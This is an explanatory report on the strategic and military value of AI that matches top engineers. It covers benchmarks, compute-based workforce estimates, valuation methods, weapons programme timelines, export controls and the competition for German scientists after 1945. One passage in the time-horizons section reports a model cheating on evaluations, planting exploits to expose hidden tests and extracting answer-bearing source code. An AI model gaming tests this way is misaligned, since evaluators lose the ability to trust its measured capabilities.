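# The military and national-security value of AI that matches top human engineers

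## What expert-level engineering AI is and how much work it can do

Expert-level engineering AI is AI that does engineering work at least as well as a leading human specialist. As of late 2026, it exists for parts of software development and computer security. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes present systems as "superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity". Governments have begun to treat such systems as a matter of national security. In June 2026, for example, the United States banned the export of two of Anthropic's Claude models.

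States have long competed for engineers because weapons, codes and networks depend on them. A human engineer takes decades to train and works in one place at a time. An AI model is a file, so its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Estimating how much engineering those copies can do is partly simple arithmetic, but it is harder to find out how often they succeed and how much human attention they need.

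An engineering task involves designing, building, testing or repairing a technical system, such as a program, a network's defences, a chip, a machine or a weapon. Expert-equivalent labour measures AI output by the hours a skilled human specialist would need to produce the same result. When an AI system spends twenty minutes on a program repair that would take a good programmer four hours, it supplies four expert-hours if the repair works and none if it fails.

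The relevant systems are frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that a company tunes during training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. The computing power used to run a trained model is called inference compute, and its supply limits how many copies can work at once. Models read and write in tokens, fragments of text that average about three quarters of an English word. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) defines an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

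### Time horizons

The best-known yardstick for this labour comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the testers first estimate how long a human expert takes over each task in a suite of software tasks. They then run the model on the tasks and fit a logistic curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length. In a methods note of March 2026, METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate p as

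T(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At 80% the formula becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, illustrates how much shorter the time horizon gets when higher reliability is required. On METR's first suite, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. These figures imply a β of about 0.8. If the same curve held at higher reliability, GPT-5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. That estimate is too far from the middle of the curve to be trusted, but the drop is steep enough to matter to anyone considering letting an agent work unsupervised on a power grid's control software.

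Horizons have grown fast. In January, METR (2026) published results for a larger suite, version 1.1, that put GPT-4 (March 2023) at 3.5 minutes, GPT-5 at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. In those results, horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its curve fitting, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) had a horizon of about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had one of at least 16 hours.

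METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Finding the length at which a model fails half the time requires many tasks around and beyond that length, but only 31 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 of the suite take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on only 5 of those 31, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Uncertainty was also large at shorter lengths. The central estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, but the upper bound was 2.3 times that, or about 12 hours. In a progress report, METR (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated.

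Newer models also cheat. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The measured horizon depends heavily on how testers treat such runs. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that capabilities are still rising and becoming harder to measure.

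### Software projects, and the people still in them

For work that would take a person weeks, finished projects are better evidence than fitted curves. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI, an agent can use a program from the command line but can't see its source code, and must reimplement it completely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the results in his newsletter, *Import AI*. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one program in 14 hours, for $251 of inference. METR and Epoch estimate that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. Of the 25 target programs, 17 had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%. The hardest was ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code.

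A similar result from outside the laboratory is the reported port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, which covered 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 a day, with one engineer supervising. Ports and MirrorCode tasks are favourable cases because they start from a program that already works, so the agents can compare each piece of their output with the original and try again when it differs. The Bun port is therefore weak evidence that one engineer could supervise agents building a system of that size that nobody has built before.

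Agents do worse without such an answer key. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this kind of internal data is a better guide than benchmarks, which favour tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. He reads OpenAI's figures as showing that the company's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

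Two smaller tests suggest the same thing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models that score highest on its index of general capability. Epoch's work is mostly research, so this is only indirect evidence about engineering. The other test separates engineering from research more clearly. Researchers from Princeton University and elsewhere gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public, then asked the papers' authors to grade the output. Clark reports that the agents solved the engineering problems, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers for weak experiments and a lack of novelty. Two papers is a very small sample, but the agents failed through poor judgement,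 settling early on a narrow line of work that they could not back out of.

Some evidence from Anthropic, where agents have the most skilled supervisors, suggests otherwise. METR investigated Anthropic's research in late 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the speedup. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check how long the speedup might last.

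This is more consistent with Naam's figures than it looks, because he is describing how far an agent gets alone, while METR was describing what an organisation gets done. A laboratory full of experts can get a great deal of work out of agents that need help every few hours, but a ministry without such experts probably cannot, even with the same model.

### Chips, airframes and machines

METR's suite and MirrorCode test only software, and there is much less evidence about physical engineering. The most useful test that includes any physical design is the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects. These include 3D modelling, computer-aided design (CAD) and architecture, as well as graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's work on the same project, and the automation rate is the share of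 projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

That rate was 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. In later results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The best rate has risen quickly but is still low. It is also an average over all the kinds of work, so it doesn't measure how often a mechanical drawing would satisfy a client. Architectural models and freelance CAD jobs are also far less demanding than a turbine blade or a missile body, which has to survive heat and load as well as look right.

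Company demonstrations go further than the tests do. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI showed the model writing code for 3D CAD parts and laying out printed circuit boards, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. But vendors choose their own demonstrations, and a board layout that looks right on a screen may not work when built. Much design work is done in graphical software, where progress has been measured. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer through its ordinary programs, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra at roughly 40 minutes a task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI has since added a CAD benchmark, BenchCAD 2.1 Core, to the charts it publishes with a new model.

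In August 2025 Anthropic asked people to make a four-legged robot carry out a set of tasks. Those with Claude's help were about twice as effective as those without it, and took 181 minutes to do the whole set. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks by itself. Clark reports that in May 2026 Opus 4.7, acting alone, did all but one of them in under ten minutes. Anthropic was testing its own model, and the work consisted of operating an existing robot.

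The gap between AI's performance in software and in hardware engineering may be due as much to how quickly work can be checked as to skill. An agent can run a program against its tests in seconds and learn from each failure. A physical part needs a trusted simulation, then a prototype, then a test stand, and each round can take weeks no matter how many copies of the model are running.

### How many agents a data centre can run

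This rough estimate of scale uses illustrative inputs that describe no particular site. It assumes that a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, and uses 5% of that capacity. It also assumes that each agent writes 50 tokens a second and runs on a model with 10^11 active parameters, the weights used to produce each token. Each active parameter requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so a token requires about 2 × 10^11 operations.

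| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 100,000 chips × 10^15 operations a second × 5% | 5 × 10^18 operations a second |
| Divide by 2 × 10^11 operations per token | 25 million tokens a second |
| Divide by 50 tokens a second per agent | 500,000 agents at once |

The estimate changes in proportion to its inputs. At 30% utilisation, the same chips would run 3 million agents, and tripling the model's size would cut any of these figures to a third.

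Utilisation is the least certain input, because chips running agents spend much of their time waiting for memory. To write each token, a chip must fetch the model's weights and the stored record of everything the agent has read so far. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* sets the time for each step to the computing time or the fetching time, whichever is longer. Fetching takes longer for agents because their histories are long. More than 85% of agents' tokens on the model marketplace OpenRouter come from cached prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, so a raw token count greatly overstates the work done.

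For this reason, Li (2026) replaces operations per second with an index that also counts memory and the links between chips, in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) calculates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times by this index in the year to mid-2026, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The index describes what hardware could do in principle, but in a check on one model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chips delivered about half the modelled throughput, according to a Russian account of the work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

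AA-AgentPerf, which Artificial Analysis launched in June 2026, directly measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt. It replays recorded coding sessions and counts the agents the system can serve before responses become too slow. NVIDIA claims that its GB300 systems serve up to 20 times more agents per megawatt than the older H200 on one open model. This is the seller's figure for a favourable configuration, but it shows how quickly agent counts based on H100-class chips go out of date.

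### From agents to expert-hours

Working out how many engineers half a million agents could match first requires an estimate of how many tokens each task takes. In October 2025, as part of an estimate of how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. An agent writing 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 tokens an hour, so on tasks within its ability it does between 0.18 and 1.8 hours of expert work per hour. Running day and night, the illustrative data centre would do the equivalent of 270,000 to 2.7 million eight-hour working days every 24 hours, before allowing for failures.

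Epoch's own estimate applies the same method to OpenAI's hardware. Epoch assumed about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, at 5% to 30% utilisation, and cross-checked the result against ChatGPT's message traffic. Together, the two calculations gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing by the tokens GPT-5 needs for eight hours of human work gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Dividing instead by the pace of human thought, which Epoch put at 380 words a minute or 240,000 tokens a working day, gives about 80 million. Epoch combined the two worker estimates into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The interval is so wide mostly because it is unclear how many machine tokens equal an hour of human thought, so better data on chips would not narrow it much. The estimate also covers only tasks that AI can already perform, a condition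 that people who quote the figure tend to omit.

A year later, projections for AI hardware had risen. Li and Bye based their estimate on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component in AI chips, for 2025 through 2027. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents running at once. Because agents work nights and weekends, that matches the weekly hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Li and Bye count hours worked without adjusting for quality, and delays in building data centres could limit the available hardware.

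Actual fleets of agents are far smaller than the illustrative data centre could hold. Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform, a sixteenth of that capacity.

The estimate must also allow for failed attempts, and the size of that correction depends on how failures are detected. Suppose agents succeed at half of their day-long tasks. If an automatic test can identify the good results, the owner loses half the output and can make it up by buying more chips. This is roughly true of software with a good test suite, and of the search for security flaws, where an attack either works or does not. If only an expert can tell a sound design from a plausible one, every attempt takes expert time, including the failures. Even at only one minute of review for each expert-hour of attempted work, the illustrative data centre would keep between 1,500 and 15,000 reviewers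 busy at every moment of the day. Few defence ministries could find that many qualified people.

Large projects also have to be divided into parts that are later combined. The economist Phil Trammell argues, in work that Epoch AI published in July 2026, that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work could limit even millions of automated researchers. Half a million agents can easily split up a search for flaws across thousands of separate programs, but the design of a new submarine reactor is hard to divide because each part constrains the others.

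## How a state can put a value on engineering labour

A government cannot decide how much to pay for expert-hours, or how closely to guard their source, from a count of the hours alone. A company can judge an engineer's work by what customers pay for the product, but a defence ministry has no customers, and some of what it most wants from engineers, such as a cipher that rivals cannot break, has no market price. A state can use several substitutes for a price, which can give very different values for the same amount of labour.

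### What makes an asset strategic

Officials often call a technology strategic because they want money or protection for it. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe tried to give the word a stricter meaning in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), which they revised in 2021. They reserve it for assets that deserve attention from the highest levels of the state, and they make the degree depend on three factors:

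strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is the asset's military and economic usefulness. The externality is the part of its benefit or harm that falls on people outside the sale, so buyers and sellers ignore it. A single military service can ignore such effects just as a company can. Nationalisation here means how far these effects stay within one country rather than also reaching its rivals, and does not refer to state ownership.

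Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores near zero on any of them is not strategic. Wheat, for example, is vital, but in most years markets supply it without government help. Published mathematics benefits many people who never paid for it, but it benefits all countries alike. The factors have no units, so the formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation.

Ding and Dafoe describe three ways an asset can score highly. Under the cumulative logic, early leaders gain experience and scale that latecomers cannot easily match, as with jet engines, and private firms may hesitate to pay the high cost of entry. Under the infrastructure logic, an asset raises output across many industries, as railways and electricity did, and its makers collect only part of the gain. The dependency logic, usually illustrated with oil, applies when a country relies on foreign supplies that it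 cannot quickly replace and that another state could cut off.

Expert-level engineering AI has some of each. The cumulative logic holds if a good model helps its owner build a better one. METR's finding that AI probably accounts for most of the recent speedup at Anthropic suggests that it does. But firms are already willing to invest. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, mentions that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a $100 billion computer. Companies are more likely to spend too little on security, because a firm whose weights are stolen may lose some customers, while its country may lose the whole advantage.

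A state can value engineering labour as it values infrastructure, because nearly every industry now depends on software. London Business School's *Defence spending fuels innovation* describes research on 125 years of US data, which found that shifting public spending toward research and development drives innovation and long-term growth, even in peacetime. This supports the general idea that publicly funded research has wide spillovers, but it is not evidence that AI labour has the same effect.

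Russell and McGravey (2025) argue in *Digital oil* that oil is a better analogy for chips and AI than nuclear technology, partly because private companies dominate both markets and both have vulnerable supply chains. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* uses the term "AI coercion" for using or withholding AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another country. Unlike an oil importer, which can store several months' supply, a country that rents a foreign model cannot stockpile the model's future work, although it can keep an open-weight model in reserve.

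Nationalisation is the weakest of the three factors. AI companies sell access around the world, so a foreign engineer with a subscription can get the same help as an American one. Weights are also easy to copy once someone has obtained them. Chips, power stations and trained staff are much harder to move, so a country probably keeps more of the benefit by having these than by being where a company first trained the model.

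The formula deals with rivalry between states and fits misuse badly. Criminals can use a model to shut down hospitals in any country, so nationalisation is low, and this makes the strategic level low too, however great the damage. A government may still have excellent reasons to prevent such attacks, but those reasons concern public safety, and its rivals may share them.

### Replacement cost, capability and denial

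The simplest way to put a monetary value on AI labour is to estimate its replacement cost, which is what a government would have to pay people to do the same work. If AI agents do 100,000 expert-years of work a year, and an expert costs $250,000 a year, the replacement cost is $25 billion a year.

The labour itself may cost far less than that. Clark reports podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that an H100-class chip that could run a human-level software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times its current spot price. This implies a spot price of about $17,000 a year. If each chip ran one such engineer, 100,000 chips would rent for $1.7 billion a year at that price and do $25 billion worth of work. Patel expects chips to become more expensive as models improve, so chip owners could capture much of that gap. A ministry that plans to rent chips later should not budget at today's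 prices.

Replacement cost overstates the value of engineering labour when nobody would have paid for the work. A ministry that would never have hired 100,000 engineers does not gain $25 billion in value by acquiring their equivalent. Replacement cost understates the value when the right people do not exist at any salary or could not finish in time. It also measures defence inputs, not outputs. Hartley, in *We need better value-for-money in defence spending*, calls the old practice of treating inputs as equal to outputs "completely unsatisfactory" and says it encouraged waste.

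Generous and colleagues give an example in which the usual cost of expertise is a poor guide. They imagine six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, producing one promising idea a year for factoring large numbers, which would break some widely used codes. Their salaries come to $1.44 million for one idea that is unlikely to work. They claim that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each attempt costs 30 cents, so the agents would be better value even if each attempt were 4 million times less likely to succeed than the mathematicians' idea.

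That calculation works only if the attempts have some chance of success and someone can check them easily. A computer can quickly check two proposed factors of a number by multiplying them. Generous and colleagues place the design of shaped charges, explosives that focus their force on a small area, in the same class, but checking those designs easily requires a simulation that engineers already trust. A thousand variations on an idea that cannot work are worth nothing, and copies of one model may well keep making the same mistake.

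Added military capability is a closer measure of what a ministry wants, which is for its forces to do something they could not do before. Suppose an air force has 200 aircraft, of which 60% are ready to fly on a given day. If agents find faults in maintenance software and raise that share to 66%, 12 more aircraft are ready. To get 12 more at the old rate, the air force would have to buy 20 aircraft, which would cost $2 billion at $100 million each. The improvement is therefore worth up to $2 billion, whether it took 500 expert-years of work (a replacement cost of $125 million) or 50,000 ($12.5 billion).

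The figures are invented, but a ministry can use the method wherever it knows another way to get the same result. The method fails where there is no substitute. For example, no number of extra aircraft can make up for a flaw that lets an enemy read a country's military messages.

Denial value is what a state gains because a rival lacks the asset. The table shows illustrative values for one state, in billions of dollars a year, relative to a world where neither state has the asset.

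| | Rival has it | Rival lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| State has it | 3 | 10 |
| State lacks it | −8 | 0 |

If the state has the asset, keeping it from the rival is worth $7 billion a year, because it raises the state's payoff from $3 billion to $10 billion. Owning the asset is worth $10 billion a year if the rival lacks it and $11 billion if the rival has it, since the state then also needs it for its own defence. Even a state that can't build the asset gains $8 billion a year by stopping its rival from having it.

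The value of denying a rival engineering labour depends on what the rival would do with it. Denial is valuable if the rival would use AI agents to find ways into the state's power grid. It has negative value if the rival would use them to make its nuclear warning system less prone to false alarms, because that helps both countries.

Preventing misuse needs a separate calculation, because people who misuse a model may not work for a rival state. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses it to do $100 billion of damage, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, and a restriction that halves the chance is worth $500 million a year. If a government adds this sum to the denial value without saying so, it is hard to tell whether restricting foreign states or checking individual users would serve it better.

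### How much sooner weapons would arrive

Generous and colleagues warn that AI could break the link between the pace of science and the much slower pace of defence programmes. How far cheap engineering could shorten those programmes depends on how much of their length is engineering. If s is that share and AI makes the engineering k times faster, the whole programme goes faster by a factor of

S = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

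The term s/k is the time that engineering still takes, and 1 − s is the time for everything else, which doesn't change. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much adding processors can speed up a program.

If a 12-year programme is 40% engineering and AI makes that part 10 times faster, the programme takes 12 × (0.6 + 0.04) years, or about 7.7. If engineering took no time, the programme would still take 7.2 years. Doubling the speed of engineering achieves half of the greatest possible saving, and a tenfold speedup achieves 90%. Beyond that, better models make little difference to the delivery date.

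| Engineering's share of 12 years | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.8 years | 9.8 years | 9.6 years |
| 40% | 9.6 years | 7.7 years | 7.2 years |
| 60% | 8.4 years | 5.5 years | 4.8 years |

The 12 years are realistic. The latest figures are in the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. The 43 major programmes that have delivered an initial capability took an average of 132 months (11 years) from their start. Another 17 that have not yet done so expect to take 149 months. GAO thinks the average will rise, because several late programmes have not set new dates and others keep the same delivery date while postponing the steps that lead to it.

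The 40% is an assumption. GAO does not separate engineering from the rest of a programme's work, and the two are hard to separate. A programme has to secure funds, agree requirements, build prototypes, test them in realistic conditions, prepare a factory and win approval for full production. GAO complains in a separate report of June 2026 that officials often measure success by money spent rather than capability delivered. According to the website Legis1, GAO attributes part of the problem to a budget process in which programmes must secure long-term funding before military leaders fully understand what they need. Agents can draft budget requests faster, but Congress still has to vote on them.

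Initial capability also comes well before a full force. It usually means that some units have received the system and can operate and maintain it. The formula leaves out the time needed to build the rest of the fleet. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should end in 2031, according to Generous and colleagues, who add that even modest changes to existing nuclear warheads typically take a decade.

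The formula may be too pessimistic. GAO lists immature technology, software deficiencies and poor test results among the causes of delay, and better engineering could prevent some of these. A design that passes its first flight test saves the months that a second would have taken, even though testing falls under "everything else". The US Navy cut its Constellation-class frigate programme from 20 ships to two after years of design instability. More engineering labour might have settled the design before construction started, if the Navy had also stopped changing its requirements.

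The Pentagon is poorly prepared to use such labour, though. Few programmes told GAO they were developing digital twins (virtual copies of a weapon fed with data from the real one) that fully met the standard of leading companies. Without something like a digital twin, agents have no quick way to check a mechanical design. Most programmes also reported staffing problems and said they had not replaced people who left, so reviewers are likely to become scarcer as designs become cheaper to produce. In Britain, Wired-Gov's *Research and development (R&D) for UK defence* reports a complaint that new technology is hard to fit into existing systems because some of those systems lack open design standards.

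Governments can shorten the slow part. The *MOD Science and Technology Spending Level Report* (2013), by Britain's Defence Science Advisory Council, says that urgent equipment for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan reached the forces within a year of the request, which the council credits to scientific knowledge the ministry already had. A government at war will also accept risks it would refuse in peacetime and skip procedures it would otherwise insist on. Cheap engineering would therefore probably do more for a country that has already decided to hurry than for one following its normal rules.

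Most of these limits don't apply to software and cyber work. A finished program needs no factory and can be copied in seconds, and automated tests can run all night. If engineering makes up 95% of a 12-month software project, doing the engineering 10 times faster cuts the project to under two months. Offensive cyber work may need even less testing, since getting into the target shows that the attack works. Defence is slower because defenders must install each repair on systems in use, and sometimes need permission to switch those systems off.

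Military software can still take as long to develop as hardware when it is part of a weapon or satellite system. The US Space Force's OCX, new ground control software for GPS satellites, had been in development for over 13 years and had cost more than $7 billion when the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. In 2019 GAO found that unresolved problems were accumulating because the programme had not incorporated users' feedback. Faster programmers would have helped only if the programme had also asked users what they needed. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense told the services to prefer a separate acquisition route for the software in weapons, with shorter requirements documents and regular contact with users. Software on that route must still go through repeated cybersecurity testing.

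### What past research spending bought

Data on past defence research give some idea of how extra engineering improves weapons. In *The Effect of Defence R&D on Military Equipment Quality*, Middleton, Bowns and colleagues (2006) used open sources to score the military equipment of 10 nations from 1971 to 2005. They compared the scores with each nation's spending on defence research and development as far back as 1951. Countries that spent more had better equipment, and equipment quality was most closely correlated with spending 10 to 25 years earlier.

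A lag of that length is plausible given how long programmes take. Thermal imaging, which lets soldiers see by heat, took about as long in Britain. The Defence Science Advisory Council traces it to government scientists at Malvern in the late 1950s, whose work led to a world-leading capability in the 1980s. Part of the delay came from the defence community, which vigorously opposed the work, arguing that nobody had stated a clear military need for it.

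The study is weaker evidence about cause. It covers only ten countries, and rich countries with large armed forces can afford better factories and more training as well as more research. The United States accounts for 70% to 80% of defence research spending in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, so one country may strongly influence such comparisons. Spending also tends to change slowly, so a country that spent heavily 10 years ago probably did so 15 years ago too, which makes the lag hard to estimate. Good equipment is also only part of military strength. Hartley, who co-wrote the study, would presumably agree, since he now wants to know what a budget adds to the ability to fight.

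If the old lag still held, engineering labour that a government bought in 2026 would have its greatest effect on equipment between 2036 and 2051. Generous and colleagues think the old lag is a poor guide to the future. They cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which reached an accuracy that would not have come until the 2070s at the earlier rate of progress. In materials science, AI found nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken researchers 160 years at their previous rate of about 2,500 a year.

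These examples are all discoveries, whereas the lag that Middleton and colleagues measured runs from spending to equipment in service. A list of promising compounds becomes tank armour only after someone has made the material, shot at it and found a way to produce it by the tonne. Generous and colleagues themselves wrote in November 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority. They add that other countries would keep such a breakthrough secret, and that nobody has a theory to predict what 100,000 agents working on a supercomputer might find. The data from 1951 to 2005 contain no comparable sudden jump in the supply of engineers.

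### Inventing first or spreading widest

A state may also gain less from having the best model than from having many people who can use a good one. Ding develops this argument in a later book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the countries that rose were those that most widely spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which are useful in almost every industry. This held even when a rival had led in the most glamorous new industry. Germany was ahead in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standard parts through its factories. Japan led in important branches of electronics in the 1980s, while the United States used computers across more of its economy.

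To benefit from a new technology, a country needs large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt it to a brewery or a shipyard, so education matters as much as invention. Suppose one country's best model raises its users' output by 60%, but only 10% of its engineers use it. The total output of its engineers rises by 6%. A rival with an older model that raises output by 40%, used by 30% of its engineers, gains 12%. Ding and Dafoe expected AI to take decades to spread, as similar technologies had before it. If they are right, a defence ministry should worry more about whether its depots and contractors can use the models than about a lead of a few months in model capability.

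AI that improves AI could change this. If two laboratories are six months apart and advance at the same speed, the gap stays at six months. If the leader's own models double its speed, after a year it has made two years of progress at the old pace while the follower has made one, and the gap has grown to 18 months. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The leader's advantage would grow before the technology had spread outside the laboratory, and some proposals for a state-led superintelligence programme assume that such a lead would be militarily decisive.

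The strength of this reply depends on whether the speedup lasts and whether followers can copy the leader. The agents in the Princeton test failed through poor judgement, so laboratories may still need people to direct the research. A leader with better models would also depend on the same shipyards, test ranges and budget votes as everyone else. Better agents might even help with diffusion by connecting themselves to a firm's old software and teaching its staff.

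Ding's argument is weakest in cyber operations. His historical cases concern the growth of whole economies over decades, while a single intelligence unit with a superior model could use it against foreign networks within days. A short lead could therefore be worth caring about in computer security but not in shipbuilding.

### What a control costs

If denial has value, a government may want to keep foreign rivals from getting a model or the chips to run it. Such controls usually only delay a rival, because it will look for another supplier or build its own. With the figures in the table above, denial is worth $7 billion a year to a state that has the asset, so each month of delay is worth about $580 million.

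The government must weigh this against the costs at home and among its allies. Ding and Dafoe describe the problem for chip-making equipment, where a ban on sales keeps machines from a rival but also deprives their makers of income. The makers use part of that income to develop the next generation of machines, and the ban gives the rival's own toolmakers a protected market. An AI company under a similar ban would lose the profit on foreign sales and the research that profit would have funded. The lost profit is less than the lost revenue because running the model costs money.

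Controls can slow domestic use too. A company that must check its users' nationality, or keep its best model off ordinary cloud services, will probably serve fewer firms in its own country, and serve them later. On Ding's account of national power, this may be the greatest harm that controls do. It is also the easiest to overlook, because firms don't report to the government the improvements they never made.

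Allies notice when a supplier cuts off a customer. Just Security ranks the risk of AI coercion above dependence on oil or chips as the next great strategic liability in world politics. An ally that shares this view may pay for a worse system that it controls itself, even if it was never the target of the restriction. The supplier will not regain all of the sales it loses this way when the restriction ends.

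Suppose these costs come to $3 billion: $1.5 billion in lost foreign profit, $1 billion from slower use at home and $500 million in orders that allies place elsewhere. The control must then delay the rival by a little over five months to be worth its cost. If the rival can get a Chinese or open-weight model of the same quality after four months, the control cannot delay it any longer than that, and will cost more than it is worth however strictly officials enforce it.

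A delay can be worth more when the aim is to prevent misuse. Four months may be enough for software companies to find and fix the flaws that a new model would expose, which protects their users permanently. This works only if defenders can use the model during those months. Defenders abroad need access too, because companies and armed forces everywhere run much of the same software.

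## Competition for weapons engineers after 1945 and after 1991

Twice in the twentieth century, governments had to decide how much it was worth to employ scarce weapons engineers and to keep them from working for others. After Germany's defeat in 1945, the victors competed for the people who had built its rockets and jet engines, mostly to gain an advantage over rival states. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Western governments paid its former weapons scientists to stay in their own countries and do civilian research, mostly to prevent misuse of their expertise.

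### German engineers in America and the Soviet Union

The American programme, Operation Paperclip, brought roughly 1,600 German scientists to the United States along with their families, according to *What Was Operation Paperclip?*. Recruiters promised them contracts and an American home, according to National Geographic. The best-known recruits, Wernher von Braun and his colleagues, had built the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, and later built missiles for the US Army.

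American officials wanted German scientists partly to keep them from other countries. In July 1946 General Joseph McNarney, who commanded US forces in Europe, advised Washington to stop trying to hold scientists inside the American zones of Germany and Austria, and to move the important ones out with their families. Washington replied that it was considering expanding Paperclip "to provide also for denial", according to a telegram in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SWNCC 257 File*. The expansion would allow up to 1,000 Germans to be in the United States at once, stay longer and bring their families. British officials heard that the Americans were moving about 1,000 experts "expressly to deny them to a potentially hostile power", according to a government paper in the History Commons archive. Allies competed for them too. Another British paper, *Russian Enticement of German Scientists and Technicians*,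 records a complaint that the French as well as the Russians were luring specialists into their zones.

American efforts to keep German scientists from the Soviet Union went badly at first. In *German Scientists* (1950), an internal CIA memo, an official called the early programme "almost a complete failure". The Americans had drawn up lists of scientists and tried to keep them with jobs, reopened laboratories and extra rations, but they had no firm policy, and immigration rules hindered them. The Soviet Union had already taken several leading nuclear scientists. One of them, a physicist named Schintlmeister, visited the American zone on a recruiting trip. The Americans could not make him a firm job offer, so they considered kidnapping him or compromising him in Soviet eyes, but he went back to Russia. The official concluded that closing borders would not work without better offers.

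His examples are nearly all nuclear scientists. The United States did better in rocketry, where it got most of the V-2's senior designers. But there too, denying scientists to the Soviets took more than putting them on a list. In another document released by the CIA, an official complains about the treatment of scientists whom the Americans had moved out of Thuringia and Saxony-Anhalt before Soviet troops took over. They were on the denial list, he
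 writes, but nobody had paid much attention to their jobs, food or housing.

The United States also bent its official policy of avoiding "ardent Nazis". In April 1948 Navy Captain Bosquet Wev, the head of the agency that ran Paperclip, told the Pentagon that most German scientists had belonged to the Nazi Party or an affiliate, and argued for recruiting them anyway, according to the National Security Archive. *Roster of Specialists Brought to the United States under the Paperclip Program* (1951), by the programme's director, Colonel Ellis, still described the programme as being for the "employment and denial" of German and Austrian scientists.

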